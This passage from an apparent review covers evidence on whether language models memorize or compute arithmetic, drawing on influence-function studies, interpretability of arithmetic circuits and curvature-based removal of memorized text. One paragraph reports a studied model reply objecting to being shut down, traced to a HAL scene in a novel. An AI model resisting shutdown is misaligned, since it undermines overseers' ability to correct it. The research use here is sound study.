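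The researchers could count how often each number appeared in the training data because the model's developers had published it. They ranked the numbers by frequency and subtracted the model's accuracy on the least common tenth from its accuracy on the most common tenth. They did the same for pairs of numbers that appeared close together, and for numbers that appeared close to the correct answer. With two solved examples in the prompt, the gaps in percentage points were:

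| Task | Overall accuracy (%) | Gap by one number | Gap by both numbers | Gap by one number and the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 25.5 | 69.2 | 83.9 | 87.0 |
| Addition | 80.6 | 29.2 | 32.1 | 44.5 |

A model that had memorized equations would show gaps like these, because common numbers appear in more equations. But, as with base 8 in the experiments by Wu and colleagues, the gaps could also arise because the model had more practice applying a procedure to familiar cases. The most common numbers also probably include 1, 2 and 10, which are easy to multiply by under any method.

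To test the memorization explanation, Razeghi and colleagues dropped the equations the model had most likely memorized, those with an average accuracy above 85%. Accuracy on the rest still depended strongly on frequency, so they concluded that the effect goes beyond memorizing whole equations. But their cutoff also removes any equation the model reliably computes, so the test does not cleanly separate memorization from computation.

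Razeghi and colleagues explicitly make no causal claim, but they suggest that a gap of zero may be a necessary condition for saying that a model reasons. This seems too strict, since a person who is learning to multiply also makes fewer mistakes with familiar numbers. A gap can also close because accuracy is close to 100%. On the task of converting decades to years, which only requires appending a zero, the gap fell from 47.4 points to 0 as accuracy rose from 76.5% to 99.6%.

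Counting also treats every occurrence of a number alike, so the 24 in "open 24 hours" counts as much as the 24 in a multiplication table. Influence scores are meant to identify which documents mattered for a particular answer.

### Deriving the influence score

The direct way to learn whether a document mattered is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the results. Nobody can do this for millions of documents one at a time. Influence functions, which come from 1970s statistics, use calculus to estimate the outcome without retraining.

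Let θ stand for the model's parameters and L(x, θ) for its loss on document x, which is lower when the model predicts the document better. We train the model to find the parameters θ* that minimize J(θ), the average loss over all N documents. Suppose we give one document x a small extra weight ε, so that training minimizes J(θ) + εL(x, θ) instead.

At a minimum, the gradient (the list of slopes, one for each parameter) is zero. So ∇J(θ*) = 0 before the change. Afterward, when the parameters have shifted by Δθ,

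∇J(θ* + Δθ) + ε∇L(x, θ* + Δθ) = 0

For a small shift, the first term is approximately HΔθ. Here H is the *Hessian*, a matrix that describes the curvature of J, or how quickly its gradient changes as the parameters move. The second term is approximately ε∇L(x, θ*). Solving for the shift gives

Δθ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(x, θ*)

Finally, let f(θ) be the quantity we care about, such as the log-probability of the model's answer. It changes by about ∇f(θ*)ᵀΔθ. Dividing by ε gives the influence score:

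influence of x on f = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ*)

Training on the document moves the parameters in the direction −∇L. Multiplying by H⁻¹ scales this movement, making it large in directions where the average loss is nearly flat and small where it curves steeply. Multiplying by ∇f converts the movement into a change in the answer's log-probability. A positive score means that giving the document more weight would make the answer more probable. Removing the document corresponds to ε = −1/N.

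A model with one parameter shows how this works. Suppose it fits the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6 with the loss (θ − x)²/2. The best θ is their mean, 3. The curvature is 1, and the gradient for the number 6 is 3 − 6 = −3. Setting ε to −1/4 gives a shift of −0.75, so the formula predicts a parameter of 2.25 without the 6. The actual mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2. The predicted shift has the right direction but is too small, because removing one of four numbers is a large change. With millions of documents, this particular error becomes negligible.

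The Hessian of a model with 7 billion parameters has 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to store or invert. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC to calculate influence scores for models with up to 52 billion parameters. EK-FAC treats the network's layers as independent and approximates each layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices, one based on the layer's inputs and the other on the gradients at its outputs. The paper applied EK-FAC only to the multilayer perceptron layers, which process each token separately, and not to the attention layers, which carry information between tokens.

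The derivation also assumes that training has reached a minimum, but developers usually stop training large models before then. The Hessian may then have no usable inverse, so researchers add a constant to its diagonal, which is called damping. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions for neural networks match real retraining poorly. They interpret the scores as estimates of a more local effect, with parameters close to those of the trained model, and they checked their approximation against that effect.

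They also expect the scores to miss some large changes during training, such as the formation of complex circuits or the reorganization that occurs in grokking. This seriously limits the scores' use for telling recall from procedure, because a network may acquire a procedure through such a change.

The scores can still show how models generalize. Grosse and colleagues traced a reply in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages all shared short runs of words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its subject. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal pleads with the crew to stay. They conclude that larger models generalize more abstractly. They also found that a passage's influence fell to nearly zero when its key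 phrases came in the opposite order, which fits the reversal curse.

### Forty facts and forty calculations

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used influence scores to test whether models retrieve the answers to simple mathematics questions. They reasoned that if a model retrieves an answer, a few documents containing that answer should strongly influence the model's response to that question and have little influence on its responses to others. If the model follows a procedure, each document that describes or uses it should have a small and similar influence on the responses to all questions of that type.

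The researchers studied two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the year in which Yale's Beinecke Library opened, and 40 reasoning questions. For both models, 20 of the reasoning questions asked for the slope of a line through two points. The other 20 were two-step arithmetic problems such as (7 − 4) × 7 for the smaller model and equations such as 5x + 21 = 91 for the larger one. The models could solve at least 80% of questions of these types. The researchers chose the factual questions so that each model got half right.

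They then scored 5 million pretraining documents, 2.5 billion tokens in total, for their influence on the log-probability of each response, including any written steps. They divided each score by the amount of information in the response to compare long responses with short ones.

A search of the 500 most influential documents for each question found the answer to 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the reasoning questions, it found two answers with the smaller model, each spread over separate documents, and none with the larger. For 13 of the 20 two-step questions, documents outside the top 500 contained at least one step of the solution, so the shortage of reasoning answers was not simply due to the sample lacking the necessary sums.

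For every pair of questions, the researchers also computed the correlation between the two questions' scores across all 5 million documents. For the smaller model, the average correlation was 0.32 between two slope questions but 0.06 between two factual questions. So a document that raised the probability of one slope response tended to raise the probability of others, even though the questions used different numbers.

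The control questions looked similar but required no calculation. One was "The slope of the line is −22. What is the slope of the line?" For the smaller model, scores for this question had an average correlation of only 0.05 with scores for the real slope questions.

Many of the influential documents were relevant to the method. Instructions for calculating a slope, in code or as a formula, appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. One was a JavaScript function that divides y2 − y1 by x2 − x1. A worksheet on the order of operations was in the top ten for 11 of the 20 two-step sums. On average, individual documents also had less influence on reasoning responses than on factual ones. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models' approach to reasoning resembles a general strategy learned from documents that show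 similar reasoning, and is unlike retrieval.

### Does shared influence show a procedure?

The missing answers are weaker evidence against recall than they seem. Thousands of documents must contain 7 − 4 = 3 in some form, so removing any one of them would make almost no difference, even to a model that had memorized the answer. Far fewer documents state when the Beinecke Library opened, so each could matter more. Counterfactual memorization can miss memorized text with many near-copies for the same reason. The cutoff of 500 is also strict. One document containing 4 + 5 = 9, a step in one of the questions, ranked 2,140th out of 5 million, which is in the top 0.05%.

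The correlations have a different weakness, which is that they partly reflect the layout of the responses and hardly seem to depend on the numbers, according to Ruis and colleagues. Most of a slope response is the same every time, because it always gives the formula, the substituted coordinates and the result. Two responses by the larger model that differed only in their numbers had a correlation of 0.89. Two responses by the smaller model that reached the same answer, −22, but used different line breaks had a correlation of 0.55. Ruis and colleagues suggest that the attention layers, which their scores leave out, may determine the numbers.

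The scores are therefore better evidence of where the models learned to set out a slope calculation than of how they do the arithmetic. If a model had learned the general formula but recalled from memory that 62 − 19 = 43, its responses to different slope questions would still depend on the same documents.

The control questions don't rule this out, because they contain the answer, so the responses don't need to show a calculation. A better control would keep the layout of the slope responses but put wrong numbers in them. If the correlations stayed as high, they would not depend on correct arithmetic.

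Ruis and colleagues checked how often two questions of the same type had a higher correlation with each other than any question of that type had with one that required no reasoning.

| Question type | Model | Pairs above that level (of 190) |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35B | 138 |
| Slopes | 7B | 120 |
| Two-step sums | 7B | 84 |
| Linear equations | 35B | 34 |

The researchers concluded that superficial similarities mainly explain the correlations for linear equations. So the evidence for a shared method is good for slopes, mixed for two-step sums and poor for linear equations.

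For slopes, however, the models' accuracy is already evidence that they aren't recalling whole answers. If all four coordinates range from 10 to 99, there are about six million slope questions with whole-number answers, and a model that gets 80% of a random selection right is very unlikely to have seen them all. The influence scores mainly add a plausible explanation of where the models got the formula.

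Code strongly affects the probability of responses to reasoning questions, but the influence rankings do not show that the models learned arithmetic from code. Among the 50 most influential documents for these questions, pages from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites with many programming pages, were 50 to 62 times as common as in the training data as a whole. Other code was about twice as common as expected. The pattern was almost identical among the documents with the most *negative* influence, so code can make these responses either more or less probable. Code was also overrepresented for the control questions.

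Ruis and colleagues scored only part of the pretraining data, so the models might rely on rare documents that the sample missed. The researchers consider this unlikely, because the top documents were clearly relevant and it would be odd for a model to learn small subtractions from rare sources. Their argument is convincing for simple arithmetic but less convincing for particular slope questions, since a page with exactly those coordinates would be rare and could easily fall outside the sample.

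They also left out the fine-tuning data, although the responses came from fine-tuned models. Developers often use fine-tuning to teach a model how to present its answers, so the documents may not have included the examples that taught these models to write out a slope calculation.

Finally, the scores estimate how much a document changes the probability of a response, not whether it makes the response more accurate. A document can make the words "Therefore, the slope of the line is" more probable without helping the model get the right number after them.

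### Removing the documents and training again

Ruis and colleagues addressed this last problem with an experiment on fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on DROP, a reading test that often requires counting or arithmetic, and on RACE, a multiple-choice reading exam. They then removed the examples with the highest influence on 50 test questions and fine-tuned the original model again. For comparison, they did the same with random examples removed, and with examples removed that were chosen by a simpler method that compares gradients and ignores curvature. They ran each condition five times, and the table gives the average accuracy.

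| Examples removed | Random (%) | Chosen by gradients alone (%) | Chosen by influence score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, 500 of 8,000 | 61 | 55 | 51 |
| DROP, 2,000 of 8,000 | 57 | 43 | 38 |
| RACE, 1,000 of 10,000 | 85 | 84 | 80 |
| RACE, 2,500 of 10,000 | 81 | 79 | 74 |

The scores clearly identified examples that, at least as a group, affected accuracy. But the experiment didn't test pretraining documents or the mathematics questions in the main study. The researchers write that repeating it on even a subset of the pretraining data would be extremely expensive.

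Another study of fine-tuned models was much less favorable to influence functions. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on a mixture of 20 harmful and 230 harmless examples, then used influence scores to find which examples had led to a harmful response. For one of the models, Llama 2, the best of three influence methods identified a harmful example 7.3% of the time. Simply comparing the model's internal representations of the texts did so 97.7% of the time.

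Arithmetic was the exception. On 1,000 problems of ten types, the influence methods matched a test problem to a training problem of the same type 94 to 99% of the time. But comparing representations did so every time, so the types must have been easy to tell apart.

Li and colleagues did not use EK-FAC, so their results do not directly contradict those of Ruis and colleagues. They also mostly judged the methods by whether the top examples belonged to the expected category, rather than by testing what happens without those examples. But when they fine-tuned models on only the selected examples, the influence methods again did worse than representations on two of three datasets and about equally well on the third, arithmetic.

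One of their explanations for the failures is that parameter changes are a poor guide to behavior. Fine-tuning on harmful data moved Llama 2's parameters about as far as fine-tuning on harmless data, but it raised the rate of harmful responses by 90.71 percentage points, compared with a change of 0.24 points for harmless data. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the influence formula multiplies the shift by ∇f and so accounts for its direction as well as its size. The formula therefore allows two shifts of the same length to have very different effects on a response.

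In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence scores could find the pretraining sentences that supported particular facts. They trained small models with and without those sentences, and selected the facts that only the models trained with those sentences had learned. The set they searched contained all the supporting sentences, so a failure to find them could not be due to sampling.

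With the best of three methods, at most 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France, and at most 26% did for models trained on Wikipedia. With a method similar to EK-FAC, 66% of the top sentences in the Wikipedia experiment mentioned only one of the two. Some of these may have helped, because the researchers had also removed many such sentences from the comparison models' data. Others were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." that probably scored highly because they were short.

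The method did better on some grammatical patterns, where up to 86% of the top sentences contained the pattern. Many of the remaining sentences contained part of it. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" might support "the boy hurt himself".

Influence scores can therefore miss documents that state a fact, even when the model needs such documents to learn it. In the study by Ruis and colleagues, the smaller model's top documents also lacked the answers to 45% of its factual questions, though it had answered half of those questions incorrectly. A sum's absence from the top 500 documents is thus limited evidence that the model did not memorize it.

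Attribution scores are more reliable for groups of documents than for single documents. For example, they worked well when Dai and colleagues used them to choose which sentences to remove in their grammar experiments. The choice of method also matters, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) raises the possibility that someone could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make about a model's data.

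### Following the training run itself

Influence functions start from the finished model and assume that it has reached a minimum. An alternative is to follow the training run step by step and calculate how a small change in a document's weight would have affected the result through every update. *MAGIC* (2025) introduced an efficient way to do this and tested it by removing random parts of the training data, retraining the models, and correlating the predicted changes in loss with the actual ones. The correlation was nearly perfect when 1% of the data was removed and lower when 20% was removed. Older methods often had correlations below 0.4.

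In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tried this method on small models learning arithmetic from scratch. Half of the training text came from the web, and the other half was generated as worked examples, single sums, explanations in words and short pieces of code. The training problems included multiplication followed by addition, but never addition followed by multiplication. The test problems used the missing order, as in "take 7, add 45, then multiply by 3". A model with 152 million parameters learned to solve all 200 of them.

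The model cannot have recalled whole solutions, because the training data contained none with the steps in this order. It had evidently learned to put the steps in a new order. But it was accurate only within the range of numbers it had trained on, so it either recalled the individual sums or computed them with a method that did not work outside that range.

Scores for the whole training run were nearly useless. For a model with 86 million parameters, the calculation overflowed and left 44.7% of the scores without a finite value. After the researchers limited the size of the intermediate values, the correlation between the predictions and the results of retraining was only about 0.2, which could easily be chance.

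By contrast, the correlation for the larger model was 0.86 to 0.99 over stretches of 100 training steps. A simple comparison of gradients at a single point in training had a correlation near zero over the same stretches. The results show that a method can accurately predict the effect of data over a short period but fail over a whole training run. The researchers did not test EK-FAC, so the results do not show how accurate the scores of Ruis and colleagues are.

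The scores of individual pieces of text also changed from run to run. When Lee and colleagues repeated training with a different random seed, batch size or update rule, the new rankings had a correlation of at most 0.09 with the old ones. But the four forms of arithmetic text kept roughly the same relative importance. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, point out that training on the same data can produce different models because the initial parameters and the order of the data are random. They argue that attribution should predict how the data affects the whole range of models that could result.

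This may explain a puzzling result from Ruis and colleagues. They gave the same 36 questions to both of their models, and the average correlation between the two models' influence scores was only 0.02. They suggest that the larger model relies on very different documents, in line with the abstraction that Grosse and colleagues reported. But if two runs of the same model can differ this much, some of the difference may come from chance. Comparing two 7-billion-parameter models trained with different random seeds would show how much.

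### Which kinds of text help with mathematics

Influence scores are more stable for kinds of text than for single documents, so researchers can use the scores for kinds of text to suggest changes to the training data, then test those changes. In *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025) calculated influence scores for the examples used to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model. Hard mathematics problems had the highest average influence on mathematics and also helped with code, while easy programming tasks helped most with code.

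They then replaced easy mathematics problems with hard ones and hard programming tasks with easy ones. After fine-tuning on the new mixture, accuracy on AIME24, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 20%, and accuracy on a programming benchmark rose from 33.8% to 35.3%. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the gain there amounts to three more correct answers. Even a larger gain would not show whether the model had learned better procedures or had seen more problems like those in the test.

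Lee and colleagues continued training their larger model from a point where it had just begun to solve the test problems, each time removing one entire form of arithmetic text from the training data. They ran each condition three times with different random seeds.

| Text removed | Problems solved (of 200) |
|---|---|
| Random text | 148 |
| Explanations in words | 143.7 |
| Code | 139 |
| Single sums | 126 |
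| Worked examples | 0 |

Without worked examples, the model in the last row may have failed to learn to combine operations, or it may have failed only to learn the test format. The test problems used exactly the same format as the worked examples, with labeled steps separated by vertical bars. A model could have learned to add and then multiply without learning to write the result in that format, much as Marosi and Antal's chemistry model learned where rings end but not to write the closing digit. Testing the models in the format of the code or of the explanations would distinguish between these possibilities.

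The influence scores were harder to interpret than the results of removal. Worked examples and single sums were more than twice as common among the most helpful 5% of texts as in the data overall, but they were just as common among the most harmful 5%. Code was also overrepresented at both ends of the ranking in the study by Ruis and colleagues. Text of a kind that appears at both ends has large effects, but these may largely cancel out, so only removing it and retraining shows whether it helps the model overall.

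Code may also help in a way that neither test would reveal. Lee and colleagues trained two of their smaller models without any arithmetic, one on code and one on web text, and then gave both the same 800 steps of arithmetic training. The model trained first on code solved 130 of the 200 test problems, and the other solved 26. During the arithmetic phase, removing the code examples did no more harm than removing random text. So code seems to have prepared the network to learn arithmetic quickly, a benefit that scores calculated only for the arithmetic phase would not reflect.

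## Evidence from inside the network, and answers that are neither recall nor rule

A network could get 226 − 68 right without having memorized the answer or following anything like the method schools teach. Several of the studies above treat evidence against one of these explanations as evidence for the other, and a correct answer rarely rules out both. Researchers can check for a third explanation by measuring a network's internal activity while it answers, then altering that activity to see whether the answer changes.

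### Neurons tuned to ranges and remainders

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined four pretrained models, including Llama3-8B and the older GPT-J. They used *activation patching* to find which components affected the answer. They ran a model on "226 − 68 =", then ran it again with one component's activity copied from a run on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =". They counted the component as important if the copied activity made 158 less probable or 38 more probable.

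A few attention heads, separate units within the attention layers, copied the two numbers and the operator to the last position in the text. Multilayer perceptron layers in the second half of the network then produced the answer. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers were enough to preserve most of the network's performance on any one operation.

The researchers then plotted the activity of each important neuron for pairs of numbers from 0 to 300. One neuron was highly active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and its output weights raised the scores of numbers in that range. Another was active when the two numbers in a subtraction were equal, and raised the score of 0. Others responded to results divisible by 8 or to numbers with a particular digit in a particular place. A matching program assigned 91% of the important neurons to at least one such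 pattern.

In an invented example, such neurons could add 47 and 38 using four partial rules, each of which gives one point to every number that fits it.

| Partial rule | What it uses | Numbers that get a point |
|---|---|---|
| The total is between 70 and 89 | Rough size of both numbers | 70 to 89 |
| The total is between 80 and 94 | Rough size of both numbers | 80 to 94 |
| The total is odd | One number is odd, the other even | All odd numbers |
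| The total is a multiple of 5 | Remainders of 2 and 3 after division by 5 | All multiples of 5 |

The number 85 gets four points, and no other number gets more than three. No single rule determines the answer, and each rule also applies to many other sums. Without the rule about odd totals, 80 and 85 would tie.

If a network works this way, disabling one kind of neuron should lower accuracy only partly, and mainly on the questions to which that kind applies. Nikankin and colleagues tested this in Llama3-8B. Accuracy on those questions fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and it fell less on other questions. They then disabled neurons from several applicable kinds at once. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 of these neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined, while disabling randomly chosen neurons lowered it much less.

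The matching program assigned a neuron to a pattern if at least 60% of the neuron's most active cases fit, which is a low threshold for broad patterns. Half of all questions have an even first number, so a neuron unaffected by parity would match "the first number is even" in about 50% of cases. Some of the 91% may be loose matches, although the knockout results suggest that many of the labels are meaningful.

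Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than robust algorithms or memorization. The evidence is strong against a table of stored sums, because a neuron that responds to every result from 150 to 180 isn't storing any one of them. It is weaker against an algorithm. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one with a given last digit, so a network with enough accurate neurons for both ranges and last digits would get every sum they cover right. That network would have a procedure for those sums, even though each part of it was a heuristic.

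### Addition on several dials

GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B are also two of the three models in which another team found something much more like an algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number *a* approximately as a weighted combination of *a* itself and the pairs

cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

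Each pair places the number on a dial with T positions. On the ten-position dial, 47 is at 7 and 38 is at 8, and adding the two rotations gives 5, the last digit of 85. The 100-position dial gives 85, but 185 has the same position on it. The plain *a* in the representation separates the two because it records overall size. The researchers call the shape formed by the dials and the straight line given by *a* a generalized helix.

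They propose that the models add by turning these dials, a method known as the Clock algorithm. The small networks that learned addition on a 97-hour clock used waves in a similar way. Turning a dial by two amounts requires an identity from trigonometry:

cos(2π(a + b)/T) = cos(2πa/T) cos(2πb/T) − sin(2πa/T) sin(2πb/T)

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a problem with the wrong first number, then replaced its internal state for that number with the helix for the right one. This restored 86% as much support for the right answer as copying in the real internal state, while a polynomial fit restored only 37%. They also found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last position, perceptron layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer.

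The account is incomplete at the crucial middle stage. Kantamneni and Tegmark show that the helix of the sum appears and affects the answer, but they could not isolate the step that builds it. They suspect that the network uses the identity above. They also say that the Clock may be one of several methods working together, particularly in Llama3.1-8B, where the helix of the sum had less effect on the answer.

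The two accounts overlap. The important neurons in GPT-J respond periodically to the two numbers and to their sum, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A neuron that is active at every fifth result can be part of a dial, but it would also count as a remainder heuristic. A small exploratory analysis in *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) similarly suggests that neurons that look like separate heuristics may be parts of circuits that each handle one digit position.

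The studies also tested the models under different conditions. GPT-J got 80.5% of sums right when the numbers went up to 99 and the prompt included instructions, but 23% when the numbers went up to 300 and the prompt contained only the sum. A model may use a method that works well on the easier set but rely on rougher rules for the harder one. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) points out that heuristics and exact computation may also coexist in the same model.

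Finding the right quantities inside a network doesn't prove that it uses them. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) tested a transformer on finding a given digit of a number N in base B. The digit in the Bᴰ place is given by the formula ⌊N/Bᴰ⌋ mod B. The transformer was almost perfect on combinations of number and base that it had not seen, and its internal state contained the quantities in the formula. But the route the researchers identified to the answer did not carry those quantities. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that models can share wave-like representations of numbers and still differ fundamentally in how those representations are organized for use. The helix alone is therefore weak evidence for the Clock. Experiments that change the answer by changing the helix are much better evidence, though they don't show how the network combines the two numbers.

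### Operations learned from the prompt

An operation that a model picks up from a few examples and can apply to new material is easier to distinguish from stored answers. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave models prompts such as "1 + 1 = 3, 2 + 2 = 5, 3 + 3 = ?", where the answer that fits the pattern is 7. They chose examples whose answers differed from the test answer, so the model could not copy one of them. With 16 examples, Google's Gemma-2 9B was right 86% of the time.

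Six attention heads were essential. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with those from a run on ordinary sums, Gemma gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads changed little. The researchers then added the outputs of the important heads, plus three weaker ones, to prompts without addition, such as "2 = 2, 3 = ?". This raised Gemma's score for the answer 4. Individually, one head raised the score of the next digit up, another lowered the score of the digit below, and a third raised the scores of all larger digits. The heads added one only in combination. This is good evidence for a general operation, and that operation too is made of parts that look like heuristics.

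The same heads also contribute to base-8 addition, which Wu and colleagues tested. Gemma appears to work out the base-10 sum first and then sometimes correct it. Ye and colleagues tested three kinds of prompts, with 100 of each.

| Units digits add up to | Sum in base 8 | Base-10 answer | Correction needed | Handled correctly (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or less | 60 + 16 = 76 | 76 | None | 93 |
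| 8 or 9 | 13 + 35 = 50 | 48 | Both digits | 16 |
| 10 or more | 25 + 16 = 43 | 41 | Units digit | 14 |

Most of the 41% average across the three rows comes from sums where the base-10 answer is also correct in base 8, so the average could be mistaken for a partial grasp of base 8. Wu and colleagues excluded such sums. Even the correct answers in the last two rows may come from adjusting a base-10 answer, so a correct answer under changed rules does not show that the model used the new rules.

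Other work has found mechanisms that depend still less on particular content. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) used sequences of random words, so associations between the words don't help. For example, after "sofa rain sofa" and "lamp tree lamp", "cup road" should be followed by "cup". Llama3-70B got 95% of such problems right after two examples.

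The researchers found three groups of attention heads that work in sequence. The first marks each word's role in the pattern, such as "same as the first word". The second predicts which role comes next, and the third finds the word that has that role. To test the first two groups, they made pairs of prompts in which the same word played different roles, and copied the heads' output from one prompt to the other. The model's answer shifted toward the word that the other prompt's pattern required. Disabling the heads in any of the three groups quickly drove the probability of the right answer to zero, whereas disabling less important heads in the same layers had no such effect until almost all were disabled.

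This is close to a rule with variables, but the researchers describe the mechanism as approximate because the heads that represent roles also carry some information about the particular words. A follow-up, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), trained small models from scratch on a similar task. With a small vocabulary and few rules, the models first relied on simple word statistics and developed the symbolic mechanism only with further training. The same model could therefore give correct answers for different reasons at two points in its training.

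A single model can also have two methods for one task. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) studied tasks that require picking out the list items that meet some condition. They found a few heads that encode the condition itself, and they could extract this encoding and apply it to another list, even one in a different format or language. In some situations, however, the models checked each item as it came up and stored the result with the item.

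### Removing the weights behind memorized text

Jack Merullo and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, removed the weights on which memorized text seemed to depend and measured what else the model lost. They worked mainly with OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data (Merullo, Vatsavaya et al., 2025, *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*).

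They relied on curvature, which also appears in the formula for influence scores. Suppose that one direction of change in the weights has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 texts, so it matters a little to all of them. Another direction has a curvature of 50 for a single memorized text and 0 for the rest. The average curvature over all the texts is 1 for the first direction but only 0.05 for the second. Directions with a low average should therefore include many that matter mainly to individual memorized passages.

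For a weight matrix W, the researchers estimated a set of output directions uᵢ and input directions vⱼ from the model's activity and gradients on about 20 million tokens. They could then write

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

The researchers ranked the pairs of directions by estimated average curvature, kept the top pairs that together accounted for 60% of the total, and set Cᵢⱼ to zero for the rest. They made this edit in only three of the model's 32 layers.

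| Task | Accuracy kept after the edit (% of original) |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Questions about a supplied text | 93–99 |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86 |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74 |
| Word-for-word completion of memorized text | 3–16 |

The researchers needed to know which passages the model had memorized only when choosing which layers to edit. In an image network trained with 10% random labels, a similar edit cut the share of those random labels that the network reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%. The share of the mislabeled images that it classified correctly rose from 10.5% to 66.5%, and its accuracy on new images also improved.

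The damage to arithmetic may mean that the model had stored its sums, since there are few enough two-digit sums to store. But low average curvature means only that a direction matters to a small part of the training text. Most web pages contain no arithmetic, so a precise adding procedure that the network used for nothing else could also have low average curvature. Merullo and colleagues mention both possibilities and say they can only speculate about the cause.

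One of their examples is slight evidence that the edit damaged computation rather than stored answers. In a word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260, so only the tens digit was wrong. Losing some partial rules might cause this error, whereas losing a stored sum would not by itself explain why the other digits were right. A better test would apply the edit to a model that can add numbers too long for a table of stored sums. If its accuracy on those fell just as much, the edit would have to be damaging something other than stored answers.

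The contrast with logic is also less clear than it looks in the table, because the percentages are not corrected for guessing. A model that scored 60% on true-or-false questions and was then reduced to guessing would still keep 83% of its original accuracy. Guessing would hardly help on arithmetic questions, which have far more possible answers. In one published example of improved logic, the edited model misgrouped the terms of an expression and evaluated one of them wrongly, but still got the right answer.

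After the edit, accuracy on common relations, such as the largest city in a country, changed by only a few points, while accuracy on company chief executives fell by 78% of its original level. The model has to recall all of these facts, so sensitivity to the edit seems to depend on how widely a fact is used, not only on whether the model recalls or computes it.

### Nouns from invented adjectives

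Much of language lacks the exact rules of arithmetic. English turns *available* into *availability* and *selfish* into *selfishness*, and adjectives in *-able* and *-ish* nearly always follow these patterns, but those in *-ive* and *-ous* can take either ending. A speaker who meets a new *-ive* or *-ous* adjective could apply a rule or go by its resemblance to familiar words, much like the learner who has to name a green circle in the partial-exposure test.

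Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, compared GPT-J with two simpler programs that they trained on adjectives and nouns from GPT-J's training data. The rule-based program extracts patterns and applies the most reliable one that fits. The precedent-based program stores the words. It adds up a new adjective's similarity to the stored words that take *-ity*, does the same for *-ness*, and chooses the suffix with the larger total. Each program came in two versions, one that counted every distinct word once and one that counted every occurrence.

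The test used 50 invented adjectives for each ending. Neither the adjectives nor their possible nouns occurred in the training data, so GPT-J could not have recalled the answers directly. The table shows how often each program chose the same noun as GPT-J.

| Ending | Rules, each word once (%) | Rules, every occurrence (%) | Precedents, each word once (%) | Precedents, every occurrence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
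| -able | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| -ish | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| -ive | 65.8 | 66.2 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| -ous | 65.7 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 70.3 |

The regular endings don't distinguish between the explanations. For the variable ones, the precedent-based program that counted every occurrence came closest to matching GPT-J. With *pepulative*, for example, the rule-based program chose *-ity*, which most similar adjectives take. But *manipulativeness* occurs 1,544 times in the training data and *manipulativity* only 26 times, and both GPT-J and the program that counted these occurrences chose *pepulativeness*.

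The margins are small, and for *-ive* the lead over the better rule-based version is not statistically significant. Even the best program disagreed with GPT-J on about 30% of the variable words; a coin flip would disagree on about half. The results fit precedents better than they fit these particular rules, but they leave much of GPT-J's behavior unexplained.

Hofmann and colleagues base a second argument on real words. For all ten endings they examined, GPT-J favored the noun from its training data more strongly when that noun was common than when it was rare. A pure rule would produce *selfishness* regardless of how often people had written it, so they conclude that GPT-J handles none of these endings by rule. The result shows that the model stores information about individual words. But a network could store common words and also have a rule, with both adding to the score, just as the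 network with corrupted sums seemed to begin an addition and then override it.

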